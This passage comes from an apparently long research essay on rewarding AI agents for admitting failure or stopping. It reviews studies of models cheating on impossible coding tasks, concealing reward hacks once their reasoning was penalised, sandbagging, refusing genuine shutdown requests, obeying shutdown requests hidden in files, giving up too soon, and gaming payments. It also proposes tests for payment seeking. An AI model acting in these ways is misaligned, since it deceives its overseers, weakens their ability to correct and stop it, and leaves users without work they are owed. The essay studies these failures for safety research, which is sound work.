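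These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the reward. The tests in the table cover only tasks the model couldn't complete as asked, so a model that gave up on everything would also do very well on them.

Rewarding admissions only on impossible tasks should reduce needless giving up, but it may not eliminate it. Suppose a share r of the training tasks is impossible, the model can't tell which ones before it tries, and faking doesn't pay. The model collects the reward on the impossible tasks whether or not it tries, so its gain from trying is

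(1 − r)q − c.

With q at 0.2 and c at 0.1, this is 0.05 when a quarter of the tasks are impossible and −0.05 when three quarters are. A model trained on too many impossible tasks could therefore learn to give up at once. A designer could prevent this by rewarding an admission only if it correctly identifies the obstacle, since a model often has to try the task to find it. Liang and colleagues rewarded explanations of unanswerable questions in much the same way.

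The agent must also be unable to create the obstacle it is rewarded for reporting. OpenAI's developers broke the tools on the agent's behalf, but an agent that could crash its own browser might do so to get the reward. Confidence scoring has a similar weakness, since it can reward a model for getting worse at hard questions.

Training on some impossible tasks doesn't guarantee honesty on others. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the contradictory programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, slightly more than o3's 49%, although OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when programming tasks were infeasible. Contradictory tests may have been too different from the obstacles it had trained on. The model could also pass these tests by cheating, whereas a missing network connection blocks the work.

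### A way to stop without a reward

Zhong and colleagues reduced this cheating without any training. In their main experiment, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to try again. It was instructed to stop if the tests were wrong, but it had no way to end the run. They then let models end the run immediately by submitting a short code that flagged the task for a human.

On the contradictory tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 started at about 50% and improved much less. The models received no reward for raising the flag, so much of the problem for the two OpenAI models seems to have been that they lacked a usable way to stop. Before rewarding an agent for admitting failure, a designer could check whether the agent has a way to act on that admission.

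Giving models the option to flag a task slightly lowered their performance on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they sometimes flagged tasks they could have finished. Zhong and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile. It might not be if flagging also earned a reward, because models would then have another reason to flag difficult but solvable tasks.

### Models that give up too soon

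Reports from 2026 describe behaviour that looks like this side effect. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers using that related model on what to do when "a turn ends before the work is done".

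A model that stops to ask for permission it already has can leave its work unfinished, just as if it had given up, while appearing careful. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tests for. It had earlier found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

None of this is good evidence that a model is seeking the reward. A model may stop early because it misjudges the task, has learned to keep its responses short, or is too cautious about acting without approval. To show that rewarding admissions of failure makes a model stop early, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the reward and compare how often each version abandons solvable tasks.

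### Why the confession gets its own reward

In the examples so far, the model must either claim success or admit failure in the same answer, so the two rewards compete. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate them. The model first answers the user as usual. Another message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

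A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

Suppose a model has faked a result and received a reward of 1 for it. If developers took back the 1 whenever the model confessed, an honest confession would have to earn over 1 more than a successful lie. If they reward the confession separately, the model keeps the 1 either way, and an honest confession only has to earn more than a lie. Developers therefore don't need to know what the task was worth, which was the main difficulty in setting an indifference payment. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

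The confession reward encourages honesty only if honest confessions earn more than lies, and a judge that can be fooled about the answer can presumably be fooled about the confession too. Barak and colleagues consider a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more by cheating. If a lie in the confession would also succeed half of the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time. They think this is likely, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to exactly what it did, and the judge only has to check that.

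One of their experiments supports this. They asked a model to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a weaker model that was bad at counting to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at spotting violations. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation.

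Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so if the model had broken instructions half of the time, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed. Most missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

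The argument for rewarding confessions is weaker if the model can predict which lies its judge will accept. Such a model could confess to a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. To catch the omission, the judge would have to search the whole answer for problems, the task that confessions were meant to make easier. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and has not yet trained models with it at large scale.

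### Could a model misbehave in order to confess?

A perfect judge would reward a truthful report of good behaviour as much as a truthful confession, so the model would gain nothing by misbehaving and then confessing. But an admission is easier to check than a claim that nothing went wrong, so a real judge might reward confessions more reliably.

Suppose honest work earns 0.5 on average, and the judge scores a truthful report of that work at 0.8. Cheating earns 0.4, and the judge scores a truthful confession at 0.95.

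| | Reward for the answer | Reward for the report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and says so | **0.50** | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Cheats and confesses | 0.40 | **0.95** | **1.35** |

OpenAI's method credits the answer only with the answer's own reward, so it strengthens honest work, which earns 0.5, over cheating, which earns 0.4. The confession reward changes only how the model writes confessions. If training instead credited the whole conversation with the sum of both rewards, it would strengthen cheating followed by confession. The training algorithm must therefore keep credit for the answer and the confession separate, even if they are already scored separately. Ordinary GRPO would not separate the credit, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same amount.

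A model that already planned for its total reward might still cheat so that it could collect the reward for confessing. Training would discourage this, because the cheating itself would earn less reward than honest work. However, the same network writes both the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other in ways this argument doesn't cover.

The published results show little sign of the problem, though they don't test for it directly. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had not misbehaved, most confessions correctly denied the misbehaviour or didn't mention it, and training changed this very little, so the model had evidently not learned to invent faults. Cheating increased in the word-counting experiment, but the weak judge was already rewarding cheating in the answers, so the increase isn't evidence that the model cheated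 in order to confess.

A model that fails on purpose might also confess only part of the truth. Barak and colleagues tested models for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) by telling them that a score above 50% would prevent their release. After training, the models seemed to confess less fully on this test, although they improved on most others. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. An agent that failed in order to collect a payment could likewise admit the failure without telling its developers that the payment had caused it.

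Developers could also undo this separation later. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a way to monitor models. If developers began using them to decide which answers to penalize in training, confessing would again lower the reward for the answer, and the model would have a reason not to confess.

### When an admission costs reward

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case in the company's own training. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, where the model often mentioned the shortcuts it was using. The report includes results from a small training run that Google used to examine the effect, which was not part of any released model.

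*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that terms related to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring, became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features fairly reflect the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who read only the model's reasoning could have concluded that the penalty was working.

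The penalty acted as a negative reward for admitting a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it in the reasoning and keeping any reward it earned. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. A developer could avoid this incentive to hide shortcuts by penalizing only those found by inspecting the finished work, as long as the size of the penalty doesn't depend on whether the model mentioned them.

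## Testing whether an agent seeks the payment

An agent that often stops early, declines questions or reports failure may be seeking the payment, or it may be cautious, mistaken about its abilities or unable to do the task. To establish that it is seeking the payment, a tester has to show that it causes the compensated event without good grounds, and that it does so because of the payment. Each of the studies described so far included one or two of the necessary checks, and together they suggest a six-step procedure.

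An invented example illustrates all six. A company trains an agent to repair software bugs, with a reward of 1 for each repair that works. Easy, medium and hard bugs are equally common, and the agent repairs 90%, 60% and 30% of them, respectively. Operators sometimes interrupt the agent because they need its server for urgent work. It then receives a payment of 0.6, equal to its average success rate.

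### 1. List the ways the agent could cause the event

The agent could get itself stopped by running the command that ends its session, telling the operators that the server is free, using so much memory that a monitor shuts it down, or writing something alarming. To find ways nobody has thought of, the tester can instruct a copy of the agent to get itself stopped and record what it tries.

An agent that seeks the payment would use these routes more than its work requires, and would probably switch to another if the tester blocked one. But ordinary work can also cause stops. For example, a large batch of software tests can exhaust the memory even when the agent gains nothing from a shutdown. The tester should check whether the agent runs large batches where small ones would do, and how often it crashes when it isn't paid for interruptions.

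### 2. Compare the payment with the continuation value

Suppose that getting itself stopped costs the agent 0.05 in effort, so that it nets 0.55.

| Bugs | Continuation value | Net reward for causing a stop | Gain from causing a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.55 | **0.25** |

The payment is right on average, but it gives the agent a reason to seek interruption on hard bugs and resist it on easy ones. The tester should measure the continuation value on a version trained without the payment, because an agent that has learned to stop early no longer shows what it could earn by continuing.

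If the agent seeks the payment, the stops it causes should cluster on hard bugs. They might cluster there anyway, because hard bugs take longer and use more memory. The tester can separate the two explanations by paying 0.2 on half of the hard bugs and 0.6 on the other half, and labeling each bug with its payment where the agent can see it. Long repairs would cause about as many stops in both halves, but an agent seeking the payment would stop more often on the bugs that pay 0.6.

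### 3. Train at several payment sizes

The tester then trains several copies from the same starting point, changing only the payment. With an effort cost of 0.05, causing a stop becomes worthwhile on hard bugs when the payment exceeds 0.35, on medium bugs above 0.65 and on easy bugs above 0.95. These invented results show what payment seeking would look like:

| Payment | Easy bugs: agent causes a stop | Medium bugs | Hard bugs |
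|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 44% | 71% |

The rate jumps on each kind of bug once the payment makes stopping worthwhile there, which a general habit of stopping would not explain.

The copy trained without a payment is essential because, as Soubki and colleagues found, an unrewarded habit can still spread if it tends to accompany rewarded behaviour. If good repairs happened to come from sessions that ended early, the bug-repair agent could learn to end its sessions early without any payment for doing so.

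Stops could also spread from hard bugs to easy ones, as abstention did in the experiments of Che and colleagues. A similar control could check for this by repeating the run with the same random choices but removing the payment only from the hard bugs.

An agent may be seeking the payment even if its behavior doesn't change with the payment's size. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the difference between a small payment and a large one, as it can for abstention rewards. The tester should therefore run at least one comparison without that division.

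### 4. Offer a costly way to cause the event

Next, the tester blocks the easy routes to the payment and adds a command that ends the session for a stated price. On a hard bug, a payment of 0.6 exceeds the continuation value by 0.3, so an agent that seeks the payment should use the command at prices below 0.3 and ignore it at higher ones. Suppose the agent uses it on 55% of hard bugs at a price of 0.1, 49% at 0.2 and 7% at 0.4.

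That pattern would be strong evidence, but the agent might also use the command because it thinks the operators want the server, or because it tries every new command. To check, the tester can offer the same command at the same price without the payment. If use at a price of 0.2 falls from 49% to 6%, the payment accounts for most of the original use.

A low rate is harder to interpret because an agent that has only learned habits may ignore a command it has never used, so it needs some practice with the command before the test. The direction of the offer also matters, since the tests of neutral language models let them pay to delay shutdown but not to hasten it.

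### 5. Measure what the agent can do without the payment

The tester now removes the payment and every way to get it, then gives the agent the hard bugs it had abandoned. If the agent repairs 28% of them, close to the unpaid version's 30%, it had kept its ability and was giving up repairs that the company wanted. If it repairs almost none, stopping was reasonable, or training had damaged its skills.

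An agent that abstains from questions it can answer isn't necessarily seeking the payment. In Che and colleagues' work, models that had collapsed into abstaining could still answer most of the questions correctly when forced to, although abstaining had earned them nothing extra. An agent may also abstain because it underestimates its ability, so the tester should compare its estimates with its results before concluding that the payment is too high.

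### 6. Repeat the test in unfamiliar settings

An agent may pursue something that usually came with the payment, such as a particular command or warning message. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 environments unlike their training environments. They point to salient features as an important influence on what agents pursue in these new environments.

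The company could move the agent from repairing bugs to writing documentation, and announce that it will no longer pay for the old command but will pay for a shutdown from overheating. An agent acting out of habit would keep using the old command. An agent that seeks the payment would let the server overheat. An agent that did neither might have no interest in the payment, or might not have noticed or believed the announcement.

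### Refusing to stop and stopping too readily

A payment for stopping also affects how an agent responds to people who have no authority to stop it. Suppose a new payment cuts refusals of genuine stop requests from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of fake requests the agent obeys from 5% to 60%. A test has to count both kinds of error, because an agent that stops whenever it sees the word "stop" would get a perfect score if only refusals counted, and one that never stops would get a perfect score if only unauthorized stops counted.

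*ShutdownMod*, the test that Biyani and colleagues developed, looks at both. It takes a record of an agent at work, inserts a shutdown request partway through, and asks a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in 150 records, which makes 63,000 trials. The share of responses that did not comply was:

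- 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks
- 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks
- 1.4% on SWE-chat, which consists of recorded conversations with real developers

For the opposite failure, Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Here the right response was to carry on. The models had no signature check in these runs, so the fairest comparison is with genuine requests that also lacked one:

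| Model | Did not comply with genuine requests | Stopped for hidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini is among the best of these models on genuine requests and Qwen is the worst, but the order is reversed on hidden requests. The comparison is a little uneven because the hidden requests all used the wording that models refused least often, but the tradeoff is still clear. Only DeepSeek had a rate below 10% on genuine requests and below 20% on hidden ones.

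Much of the refusal came from doubt about who had sent the request. When the models could check signatures, Claude Fable 5's refusal rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 23.0% to zero and Qwen's fell from 47.5% to 11.7%. But doubt does not explain 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, which came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of those may have been mistakes rather than refusals, since in 19% of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

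On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of the record to 1.2% for those near the end, where models more often wrote that they had nearly finished. This may reflect continuation value, since an agent close to a reward has more to lose by stopping. A fixed payment might therefore be too small late in a task. On Terminal-Bench, however, the rate peaked in the middle and then fell, partly because Qwen was less suspicious of later requests.

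Neither kind of failure shows payment seeking, because the models weren't paid for stopping. A model that obeys a hidden request may be gullible, and a model that refuses a genuine one may be suspicious or intent on its task. The models also couldn't influence whether a request arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would look fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop, or provoked its operator into asking. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, where the agent can tamper with it. Combining this with several payment sizes would test payment seeking directly.

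Such a test should also be hard to recognize, because an agent might behave better when it knows it is in a test. Two other language models estimated how likely each record was to come from a test. With the shutdown request included, their average estimates were 95% for SWE-bench, 98% for Terminal-Bench and 79% for SWE-chat. They gave records of real use 81%, so they could hardly tell the SWE-chat tests from real use.

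### Changing what a model believes about its reward

When the company announces a new payment for overheating, the agent may infer that the company wants the server to overheat. It would then be trying to please the company, but its behaviour would look the same as if it were seeking the payment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the o3 study described in the first section. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

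Their solution is to train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards one behaviour and the developers want the opposite. They train a second copy on documents in which the developers want the first behaviour and the grader rewards the opposite. If the first behaviour is more common in the first copy than in the second, the model favours the grader over the developers, and the difference between the two rates measures how strongly.

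*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* instills these beliefs through training because a model may disbelieve a claim in its instructions or recognize it as a test. In one example from the full paper, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code the users wanted.

The experiment closest to a paid event concerned admissions of failure. The documents described tasks that agents could not complete without breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded agents for secretly breaking the rule, while OpenAI's leadership wanted them to admit failure. The other version swapped these preferences. The researchers then made o3 promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and gave it a programming task that it could finish only with that tool.

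| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A payment for admitting failure might therefore work very well on a model like the later one, but only while the model believes the payment applies. If it came to believe that nobody was grading its admissions, it could stop being honest. Like any real reward-seeker, it might also seek a payment it had never received. The experiment doesn't show that the model would cause a failure to get paid for admitting it, because the forbidden tool was an obstacle the researchers had created.

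Tests on models trained to please a particular authority give good reason to trust the method. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. In a version that Redwood Research trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, and vigji reported that the same approach found no effect in Olmo 3. The o3 result therefore justifies testing other models but does not predict how they will behave.

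The company could adapt the method to its bug-repair agent. One copy would learn that the grader pays for interrupted sessions while the developers want finished repairs, and another would learn the opposite. If the copy that expected payment for interruptions caused many more of them, a wish to please the developers could not explain the difference.

### Which training makes payment seeking more likely

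*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why a trait becomes more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how much different training pressures change how common a trait is, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. For a paid event, this kind of breakdown could help show how much of a rise in stopping came from the payment and how much from other pressures. The third step of the procedure can establish this only by training extra copies.

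The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at first. The variety required follows roughly a power law.

This matters for designers who want to pay for abstention, failure reports and deferral across thousands of different tasks. The strategy of taking a payment whenever it is worth more than doing the task helps an agent in all of them, while a habit such as running one particular stop command helps in only a few. The strategy should have less of an advantage when designers pay for only one event in one kind of task. The o3 results also changed greatly between early and late training, so a developer should repeat the test at several stages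 rather than once at the end.

If the agent seeks payment, the company could lower the payment on hard bugs to 0.3, their continuation value. It could also make use of the agent's interest in being paid. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended motives, especially some forms of reward-seeking, may take few resources to satisfy. Developers could pay such an AI as long as they did not notice it acting dangerously, which would give it less to gain from taking power and make it more willing to reveal what it wants. Because this payment doesn't depend on an interruption or a failure, the AI would have no reason to cause one. But it would have a reason to hide dangerous actions, since the payment stops only if the developers notice them.
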